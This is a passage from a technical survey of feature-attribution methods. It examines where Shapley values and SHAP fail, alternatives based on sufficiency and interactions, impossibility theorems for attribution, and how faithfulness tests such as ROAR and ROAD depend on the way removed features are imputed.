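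The most common problem, a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature, is often harmless. One of the functions in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* works like a lender with two rules. The strict rule requires a high salary and low debts, and the lenient rule requires only a high salary. The lender applies the lenient rule to an applicant with a low salary and high debts, and refuses him. Only his salary is relevant, because a low salary means refusal under either rule. If all combinations of salary, debts and rule are equally likely and approval counts as 1, the Shapley values are −0.417 for salary, −0.042 for debts and +0.083 for the lenient rule. Salary still ranks first by magnitude, and the lenient rule's small positive score makes sense because that rule improves an applicant's chances.

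The Shapley values for another of their functions are harder to defend. The function works like a warning lamp that lights only if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors has failed. The power is on and all the sensors work, so the lamp is off. Three working sensors keep it off whether or not the power is on, so the power is irrelevant. But the power scores +0.17, which is larger in magnitude than each sensor's −0.12. Someone who used the top-ranked feature to explain why the lamp is off would therefore choose an irrelevant one.

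In a Boolean function, a relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a model outputs x1 when x3 = 0 and x2 when x3 = 1, and we explain its output of 1 at (1, 1, 1). The subset {x2, x3} is minimal and sufficient, so x3 is relevant. Learning x3 raises the expected output by 0.25 if we know only x2, and lowers it by 0.25 if we know only x1. These changes cancel, and x3 adds nothing to the remaining subsets.

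Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can get the highest score with any number of features from four up, so the problem isn't limited to tiny models. Their proofs don't show that it is common in larger ones. They prove that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion functions of five features. They call their bounds loose and leave the true frequencies to future research.

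### Numeric labels and smoothness

If 0, 1 and 4 in the two-feature model are class labels instead of quantities, averaging them is meaningless. Renaming class 4 as class 2, for example, would change the scores from 0 and −0.5 to 0.25 and −0.25.

One criticism is that the examples depend on such labels. The lamp example already avoids this problem, because the average of a yes-or-no output is a probability. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond to the criticism with models whose outputs are continuous. In one, both features are uniform between −0.5 and 1.5. The output is x1 if x1 is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is x2 − 2 if x2 is below 0.5, and x2 + 1 if it isn't. At (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output at 1, but x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and x2 has a Shapley value of 0.5.

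That model's output jumps when x1 crosses 0.5. Létoffé and colleagues therefore construct a family of Lipschitz-continuous models, whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. Researchers use such limits to stop small input changes from altering a prediction. The feature that determines the output still has a Shapley value of 0, and the irrelevant one has a value of α, which can be any nonzero number. For infinitely differentiable models, they only sketch a construction.

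The problem therefore can't be dismissed as an effect of numeric labels or sudden jumps. But in this family, the irrelevant feature gets a large, misleading score only if the function is steep, so a tight limit on the slope would keep the score small. With α = 0.5, for example, the output is 1 at (1, 1) and −14 at (0, 2), and in places it changes by 15 for each unit of x1.

### Two meanings of influence

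A defender of Shapley values can accept all of these calculations and still reject the criticism. Shapley values divide up the difference between an output and its average, and a feature can account for part of that difference without helping to guarantee the output. In the two-feature model, the output at (1, 1) is 0.5 below average. The output of 4 at (0, 0) raises the average, and x2 = 1 rules out that input. This is a sensible reason to give x2 a negative score, even though x1 alone guarantees the output.

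This reply works better for x2's score than for x1's, because a reader who sees a score of zero for x1 can't tell whether x1 has no effect or has two large effects that cancel.

Huang and Marques-Silva answer that people widely take Shapley values to measure a feature's actual influence. They quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, in which a feature scores zero if it "has no influence on the prediction". The null-player property supports that claim only if "no influence" means that the feature adds nothing to any subset. In the two-feature model, x2 fails this condition because it lowers the expected output by 1 when it joins first. But a reader could easily take the claim to mean that x2 should score zero if changing it would leave the output being explained the same. Huang and Marques-Silva worry that such readers will look for the cause of a prediction in the wrong features, though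 they don't test this on users.

Relevance also ignores how likely each combination of values is, so one unlikely exception can make a feature relevant. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features and outputs x1, except that it outputs 0 when x1 is 1 and all the others are 0. For an input of all ones, fixing x1 = 1 keeps the output at 1 in 511 of the 512 possible cases. Because of the one exception, {x1} isn't sufficient, and all ten features are relevant. Listing all ten as relevant would be correct but wouldn't show how little nine of them matter.

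### Shapley values built on sufficiency

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function. Its main proposal sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient in the worst case and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orderings of the features in which adding it completes a sufficient subset. Political scientists measure voting power the same way, by the share of orderings in which a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

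In the two-feature model, v is 1 for {x1} and for both features, and 0 for {x2} and the empty set. Adding x1 makes the subset sufficient whether it is added first or second, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The table shows the scores for the other examples, calculated the same way.

| Example | Usual Shapley values | Sufficiency-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model | x1: 0; x2: −0.5 | x1: 1; x2: 0 |
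| Lender with two rules | Salary: −0.417; debts: −0.042; rule: +0.083 | Salary: 1; debts: 0; rule: 0 |
| Warning lamp | Each sensor: −0.12; power: +0.17 | Each sensor: 1/3; power: 0 |
| Model that outputs x1 or x2, depending on x3 | x1: 0.125; x2: 0.375; x3: 0 | x1: 1/6; x2: 2/3; x3: 1/6 |

Létoffé and colleagues prove that these scores are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient, so each contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions can't cancel. A feature that contributes 1 turns an insufficient subset into a sufficient one, so every minimal sufficient subset of the new subset contains that feature, which makes it relevant.

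The new scores omit much of the information in the usual ones. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. They add up to 1 instead of the difference between the output and its average. Changing the 4 in the two-feature model to 4 million would leave the scores the same. Létoffé and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the scores no longer depend on the numbers assigned to the classes. It is a disadvantage if the output is a price or a credit score and the user wants to know how much each feature contributed.

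For numeric outputs, the analyst must also choose a tolerance, the largest change that still counts as the same prediction. In the two-feature model, any tolerance below 1 gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. With a tolerance of 1, the output of 0 at (0, 1) counts as unchanged, so x2 is also sufficient and each feature scores 0.5. With a tolerance of 3, no change counts as a different prediction, so both features score 0.

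The scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose usual Shapley values we can compute efficiently, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

They also propose using the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are known, a value function that takes less computation. An analyst can estimate the resulting scores with the SHAP software by replacing the model with one that outputs 1 when the prediction matches the original and 0 when it doesn't. They tried this on six small decision trees from their earlier work on misleading scores. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. But the power still ranks first in the lamp example, because when the output is already yes or no, the exact scores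 change at most in sign.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, make the worst-case version practical by checking a sample of rows instead of every possible input. A subset of features counts as sufficient if no row in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and 0.0 for the digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. But they treat their own scores as the correct ones, so the experiment shows only that the two methods often disagree.

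Checking sufficiency on a sample also weakens the guarantee about irrelevant features. Suppose f = x1 and the sample contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), x2 alone counts as sufficient because no row has x2 = 1 and a different output. Each feature therefore scores 0.5, although the model never uses x2. Adding the row (0, 1) would correct the scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method is accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model.

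## What can be inferred about a model from its attributions?

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One model outputs their product, x1·x2, and another outputs their average, (x1 + x2)/2. At (1, 1), both models output 1.

| Known features | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 or x2 alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the product, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In the average, each feature contributes 0.5 in either order. Both models therefore have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1). But if x1 changes to −1, the product falls to −1 and the average falls to 0. If both features change to −1, the product returns to 1 and the average falls to −1.

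The features here are independent, so marginal and conditional imputation agree, and the scores are exact. Even so, someone who sees only the scores can't tell how changing x1 will affect the model's output.

### What additive scores leave out

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) traces this problem to Shapley's additivity property. Its example is a model that multiplies any number of independent features, each with a mean of zero. Withholding even one feature makes the expected output zero, so the Shapley values split the output equally. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets a score of 1/3.

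Kumar and colleagues object that the three features get equal scores even though their values are very different. Equal scores make sense for proportional changes, because doubling any of them doubles the output. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the third raises it to 11.

Kumar and colleagues compare Shapley values with a scoring rule that drops the additivity requirement and divides the total equally among all the features that matter. This rule would be useless for a linear model, because a feature with a coefficient of 100 could get the same score as one with a coefficient of 1. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features together.

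A score can also mislead about the direction of a feature's effect even when the feature has no others to interact with. Their example is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard normal. The average output is 0, so at x = 1 the feature scores +2. The output is at its maximum there, so moving x in either direction lowers it, but someone who wants a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to raise x.

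### Reporting the interactions

One reply to Kumar and colleagues is to report the interactions as well. We earlier broke Ana's score into a piece for each feature and a piece they share. With two features, the shared piece is

v(both) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(none).

At (1, 1), the product has a shared piece of 1 and each feature's own piece is 0, while the average has a shared piece of 0 and each feature's own piece is 0.5. A Shapley value adds a feature's own piece to half of each piece it shares with one other feature, a third of each piece it shares with two others, and so on. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, so a list of the pieces shows a difference between the models that the Shapley values don't.

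The complete list of scores, one for every group of features, is too long to read when there are many features. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) therefore defines n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. With n = 1 these are ordinary Shapley values, and with n equal to the number of features they are the complete list. For 20 features, there are 20 scores at n = 1, 210 at n = 2, and more than a million at n = 20.

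Scoring only groups of up to n features can create misleading scores. Suppose a model outputs x1·x2·x3, where each feature is independently −1 or 1, and we explain the output of 1 at (1, 1, 1). If we score groups of every size, the only non-zero score is 1, for the group of all three features. With n = 2, each pair scores 0.5 and each single feature scores −1/6. These scores also add up to 1, but the model has no single-feature or pairwise effects.

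The pieces also depend on the imputation rule. For f = x1 at (1, 1), where the two features have a correlation of 0.9, marginal imputation gives x1 a piece of 1, and x2 and the pair pieces of 0. Conditional imputation gives x1 a piece of 1, x2 a piece of 0.9 and the pair a piece of −0.9, so the explanation includes an interaction even though the model uses only one feature.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal n-Shapley values correctly decompose any model whose interactions involve at most n features, even if the features are correlated. Conditional imputation has this guarantee only for independent features. The case n = 1 covers additive models, which are sums of curves, each depending on one feature. In such a model, a feature's marginal score is the height of its curve at the input minus the curve's average height. The difference between a feature's scores at two inputs is therefore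 exactly the effect of changing that feature from its value at one input to its value at the other. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on census data about travel and explained it with KernelSHAP, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

Other trained models can be far from additive. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the groups of interacting features, weighting each group by the size of its piece of the model. This measure is 1 for the average of x1 and x2, and 2 for their product. It varied widely across additive models, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four datasets. More interaction didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive models.

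High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. On an artificial checkerboard pattern, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one, even with up to a million samples per average. With too few samples, false lower-order effects appeared. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that its faster method for causal Shapley values can also compute interaction terms.

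### A theorem about guessing

In Kumar and colleagues' example with one feature, a positive score was misleading about the effect of raising x, and interaction terms don't solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure is general.

They treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user sees the scores for one input and must choose between two claims about the model near that input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers the output". The user can apply any rule to the scores, including one with an element of chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

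- Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the first claim when it is true, for whichever model makes that probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the rule accepts the second claim when it is true, again for the least favourable model.

A user who ignores the scores and accepts the second claim with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so random guessing always gives a sum of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can give a higher sum if the following conditions hold.

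- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. This is Shapley's efficiency property.
- **Linearity.** If the model is additive, each feature gets the score it would get if its own curve were the whole model.
- **Richness.** The possible models include ones that fit either claim near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.
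- **Distant reference values.** At least some of the background data, or the baseline, lies outside the neighbourhood that the claims describe.

Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear when features are correlated, because they can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model doesn't use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but haven't proved one.

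A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose we explain the output at x = 0. By completeness, the score is f(0) minus the average output. One claim is that f = x within 0.2 of zero, and the other is that f = −x over the same range. Each model in the table continues in the same straight line below −0.2 but can change slope above 0.2.

| Near x = 0 | Slope above 0.2 | Average output | Score at x = 0 |
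|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −5.25 | −1 | +1 |
| Falls | −7.25 | −1 | +1 |
| Rises | +7.25 | +1 | −1 |
| Falls | +5.25 | +1 | −1 |

A rising model and a falling one can both have a score of +1, or both −1, because we can give either any score by choosing its slope far from the input. A rule that accepts the second claim with probability q when the score is +1 does so for both the rising and the falling model with that score, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q. With more features, the same construction works on one feature's curve, because linearity makes the other curves irrelevant to that feature's score.

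A second explanation, at x = 0.1, would help here. In the first row, its score is 1.1, so the model rises. But by completeness, the difference between the two scores is f(0.1) − f(0), which the user could have found by running the model at both points.

### Is the failure typical?

The theorem is about worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study how often, on average, a score has the wrong sign. They consider random models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is standard normal, and explain them at x = 1. Under their assumptions about the data, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

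For example, suppose n = 2, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The score is then a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. But a user who knew the form of the model could calculate a from the score, and then calculate the slope exactly. In this family, the sign of the score is a bad guide to the slope, although the score's value still carries information about it.

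Their experiments used trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and asked two questions:

- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? They predicted yes if the score was above a threshold.
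- Does changing the feature affect the output unusually strongly, compared with other cases in the dataset? They predicted yes if the score's absolute value was above a threshold.

The experiments used 40 thresholds. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

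The results are good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. They also cite work on fairness that uses the scores to decide which features to adjust.

But the first prediction rule would fail even on a linear model. If f = x and x is symmetric around 0, raising x always raises the output, but the marginal score is x itself, which is negative for half of all inputs. A user who knew the feature's average could recover the coefficient exactly by dividing the score by the feature's distance from that average. The experiments therefore don't show how well a user could predict with both the scores and the feature values.

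LIME's better results may not apply to the standard LIME software, because Bilodeau and colleagues drew samples close to the input, which the software's default settings for tabular data don't do.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. One extra run at (−1, 1) distinguishes the product of x1 and x2 from their average. A lender can enter a higher salary into the model to find out whether it would get an applicant approved.

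A finite number of runs can answer a question about a whole interval only if the output can't change too fast. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 for each unit of a feature, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. Any such change would make the output differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, so five evenly spaced runs would detect it.

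Checking many features together takes many more runs. For ten features that can all vary at once, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs on random inputs would give a roughly 90% chance of detecting a change in the output. This estimate applies to changes well inside the region being searched. If the output changed only in one corner, random sampling would need about a thousand times as many runs.

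Running the model also doesn't avoid the problem of off-distribution inputs. A refused applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so what she can learn about it depends on the explanation she receives.

### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a general definition of when an explanation is informative about a model. Suppose we know that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees with at most three levels of splits, and we know its prediction for one input. Some functions in the class match that prediction, and fewer also match the explanation we receive. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the functions that match both have a lower Rademacher complexity than those that match the prediction.

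Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. We draw some random inputs, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and pick the function in the class with the highest average of label times output. The complexity is the mean of this highest average over many repetitions. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a class with only one function has 0.

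For example, suppose a model is x1·x2, (x1 + x2)/2 or x1, with each feature independently −1 or 1. All three functions output 1 at (1, 1), so the prediction alone rules out none of them. Their complexity with one random input is 0.625. Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) rule out x1, which would have values of (1, 0). This reduces the complexity to 0.5, so the Shapley values are informative. Adding the interaction term would leave only one function and reduce the complexity to 0.

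Larger classes give very different results. The table covers continuous features and models with bounded outputs.

| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and can't change too fast |
| Marginal Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a limited depth |
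| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Decision trees of any depth |

The gradient at an input doesn't limit the output even a short distance away, because a differentiable function can have any slope at the input and then bend sharply. Limiting the slopes alone isn't enough, because a function with tiny, rapid ripples can still have an unrepresentative slope at one point. But if the slope is 2 at the input and can change by at most 1 per unit, raising the feature by one unit must raise the output by between 1.5 and 2.5.

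Marginal Shapley values use the model's outputs over a much larger region, so their failure is more surprising. They depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. When the features are continuous, random inputs almost never share an exact value with it. A deep enough tree can therefore use very small regions to fit any labels on random inputs and still produce the required scores.

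Günther and colleagues prove that this remains true for additive models whose curves are deep trees. Marginal scores describe such a model exactly at the input, because each score is the height of a curve minus its average. But a deep tree's curve can jump immediately to either side of the input. An explanation can therefore be faithful without being informative, as in the extreme case where it just repeats the prediction.

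An anchor with 100% precision is different because it describes a whole region. If every input that satisfies the rule gets the same class, we can exclude every model that gives another class to a substantial share of that region. An anchor with 99% precision supports a much weaker inference because we don't know where the exceptions are, and in a deep tree they can lie around any finite set of test points.

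Developers can therefore make explanations informative either by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity or by giving an explanation that covers a region. For instance, they could report the gradient and guarantee that it changes slowly within a stated distance. Günther and colleagues prove that such a gradient is informative if the model's slopes are also limited. They doubt that current explanations of single predictions are suitable for high-risk uses, including those covered by the European Union's AI Act, without this kind of information.

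### How much this matters for trained models

Günther and colleagues report no experiments, and their negative results assume very little about the model. In practice we usually know more about a model than that it is a decision tree. If the true outcome changes gradually with income, a forest trained on plenty of data will usually give similar outputs for similar incomes, even if its trees are deep. The theorem does not account for such regularities unless we build them into the class of possible models. That requires evidence that the model has them, however, and the forests in Hooker and Mentch's simulations behaved erratically where there were no data.

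The positive results are also weaker than they sound. For shallow trees, the proof uses only the sum of the Shapley values, which reveals the model's average output. An explanation that reported only the average output would count as informative for the same reason. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation gives, and leave this for future work.

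The guarantee for shallow trees also doesn't automatically cover the ensembles that people use, because a sum of 300 three-level trees can have far more distinct regions than one such tree. The developer would need to show that the ensemble as a whole is simple enough.

One possible objection is that an applicant only wants to know why the lender's model refused her, not to reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods use the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their explanations should reveal something about that behaviour. This is convincing if she wants to know what to change, because that depends on how the model treats other inputs. It is less convincing if she only wants to know how her prediction differs from the average, since a marginal score answers that exactly in an additive model, however irregular the curves are.

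A correct inference about one trained model may not apply to another. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, and one training run produces f = x1 while another produces f = x2. A faithful ranking must put x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues more generally that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to every equally good model, stay the same across those models, and order every pair of features. It proposes combining attributions from many models. The combined ranking can be more stable, but an applicant who was refused on the basis of one model's output needs an explanation of that model.

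## How can faithfulness be tested when the test removes features?

When two explanations disagree about which features matter, one test is to remove the features that each ranks highest and compare how much the model's output changes. The test needs its own rule for imputing the removed features, and the same explanation can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### What the tests measure

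Four tests are common.

- Deletion curve: remove the features one at a time, highest score first, and record the output after each step. The faster it falls, the better the explanation.
- Insertion curve: start with every feature removed and restore them in the same order. The faster the output rises, the better.
- Comprehensiveness: remove the whole reported subset at once and record the drop in the output.
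- Correlation: remove many different subsets, and correlate the sum of each subset's scores with the drop in the output.

Ana's baseline Shapley values were 50 for salary and 30 for debts. If the test also uses baseline imputation, deleting her salary first takes her score from 100 to 30 and then to 20, while deleting her debts first takes it to 50 and then to 20. The deletion curve therefore favours ranking salary first. So does the insertion curve, because restoring salary first raises her score from 20 to 50, while restoring debts first raises it only to 30. Comprehensiveness is 70 for salary alone and 50 for debts alone.

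Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the scores, so scores of 79 and 1 would do as well as 50 and 30. The correlation test uses their sizes, but only partly. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as the correlation, over subsets S of one fixed size, between

Σ_{i in S} φ_i and f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to a baseline).

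Because every subset has the same size, adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, suppose a model with three features computes f = 3·x1 + x2, and we explain its output at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros. Scores of (3, 1, 0) give a perfect correlation, but so do scores of (13, 11, 10), even though they give the unused x3 almost as much credit as the other features. Infidelity is higher for the second set because it compares the sizes of the predicted and actual changes.

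### The test can favour its own imputation rule

Suppose again that f = x1, that x2 is an exact copy of x1, and that each equals 1 with probability 0.5. We test explanations of the output f(1, 1) = 1.

| Features removed | Output, conditional imputation | Output, marginal imputation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under conditional imputation, removing x1 doesn't change the model's output, because we can infer x1 from x2. The test therefore rates x1 as unimportant even though it is the only feature the model uses, and ranking x1 first gives the same deletion curve as ranking x2 first. Under marginal imputation, only removing x1 changes the output, so ranking x1 first gives the better curve.

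With a third, independent feature, the choice of imputation rule can reverse how features rank. Suppose f = 2·x1 + x3, with x2 still a copy of x1, and we explain the input (1, 1, 1). Removing x3 lowers the output by 0.5 under both rules. Removing x1 lowers it by 1 under marginal imputation but by 0 under conditional imputation. Researchers therefore can't use this test to choose between the two rules, because they must pick one to run it.

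Covert and colleagues measured this effect on 100 images of handwritten digits. They ranked pixels by Shapley values under several removal rules, then deleted the highest-ranked pixels first. They were explaining the classifier's error, so a higher deletion score, meaning a larger error, is better. The surrogate in the table is a second network that approximates conditional imputation, much like the regression method described earlier.

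| Rule used for the explanation | Test fills with zeros | Test uses the surrogate | Test uses a separate model trained with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Marginal | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The zero-based explanations did best when the test filled removed pixels with zeros, and the surrogate-based explanations did best when the test used the surrogate. The separate model in the last column doesn't copy any explanation method's procedure, but Covert and colleagues point out that it measures how much information the chosen pixels contain, regardless of how the original classifier makes its predictions. Its results resemble the surrogate's because both approximate conditional imputation.

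### Retraining after removal

Filling with zeros also creates off-distribution images, so the output may change even if the removed pixels didn't matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on altered photographs reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the original drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

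Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows.

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy after the highest-scored pixels are removed indicates better scores, and a random ranking serves as a control. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels at five levels of removal on three datasets, training five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in all. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both score many noisy copies of an image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores,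 while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

The usual objection is that ROAR tests a retrained model, not the original one. Suppose f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1. Removing x1 from all the data doesn't reduce accuracy, because the retrained model learns to use x2, so a correct explanation of f looks useless. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the key features in the dataset more than those in a particular model.

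Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, and that testing several levels of removal can reveal redundant features. A fall in accuracy is better evidence than no fall, but it isn't proof, because the original model may not have used a feature that the new model relies on.

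Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they started removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR, which it is if the aim is to find informative features.

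It is less clearly a success if the aim is to describe the original model. All 16 features shared a source of noise. A least-squares model like the one in the test can use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the informative ones, as the model x1 − x2 did in the discussion of LIME. Such a model depends on all 16 features, so removing any that it used to cancel noise should lower its accuracy.

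### When the hole reveals the answer

Retraining can also make the test reject a correct explanation. Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the test paints the object grey. A new network trained on these pictures can still find the answer from the position of the grey patch, which is the same kind of leak as encoding. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the test rejects the explanation.

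Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the leak from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where I is mutual information, which STRIPE-X also uses. The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information that the filled image hides.

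In the left-or-right example, suppose both sides are equally likely, so the class contains one bit of information, and the background contains no information about the class. If the grey patch is visible, the terms are 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so a network can reach perfect accuracy. If the filling hides the patch completely, the terms are 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the network can only guess.

The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the whole photographs. This may help explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On the same dataset, removing the pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP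 (a version of SHAP for neural networks), integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy after retraining until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Rong and colleagues address this problem by filling in the removed pixels less visibly. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

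They compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods. In one comparison, one version removed the most relevant pixels first, which should make accuracy fall quickly, and the other removed the least relevant first, which should make it fall slowly. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two versions produced the same ranking and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

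| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues drop retraining because it barely changed the rankings under the new filling, and they call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. It also runs the original model, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

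These figures are good evidence that the choice of filling caused much of the earlier inconsistency. The new rankings could still be wrong, because consistent tests can share an error. Filling a pixel from its neighbours is a rough form of conditional imputation. If a model relies on a pixel whose neighbours have nearly the same value, filling it in this way barely changes the output, as with x1 and its copy.

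In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found an error that ROAR and ROAD share. They altered finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. On three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to score better, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already raised this possibility. Smoothing the maps of one method, InputIBA, brought its ROAR results level with those of two methods that naturally produce smooth maps.

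A likely reason is that removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out whole patches, whereas using a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can reconstruct the missing ones. On CIFAR-10, adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89. Some of the improvement could be genuine, because averaging nearby scores can reduce noise and improve the ranking without adding information. A ROAR score doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

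### When removal shifts the prediction

Removing features can also push a model towards one particular class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An explanation computed from such outputs could attribute the tumour prediction to the irrelevant parts.

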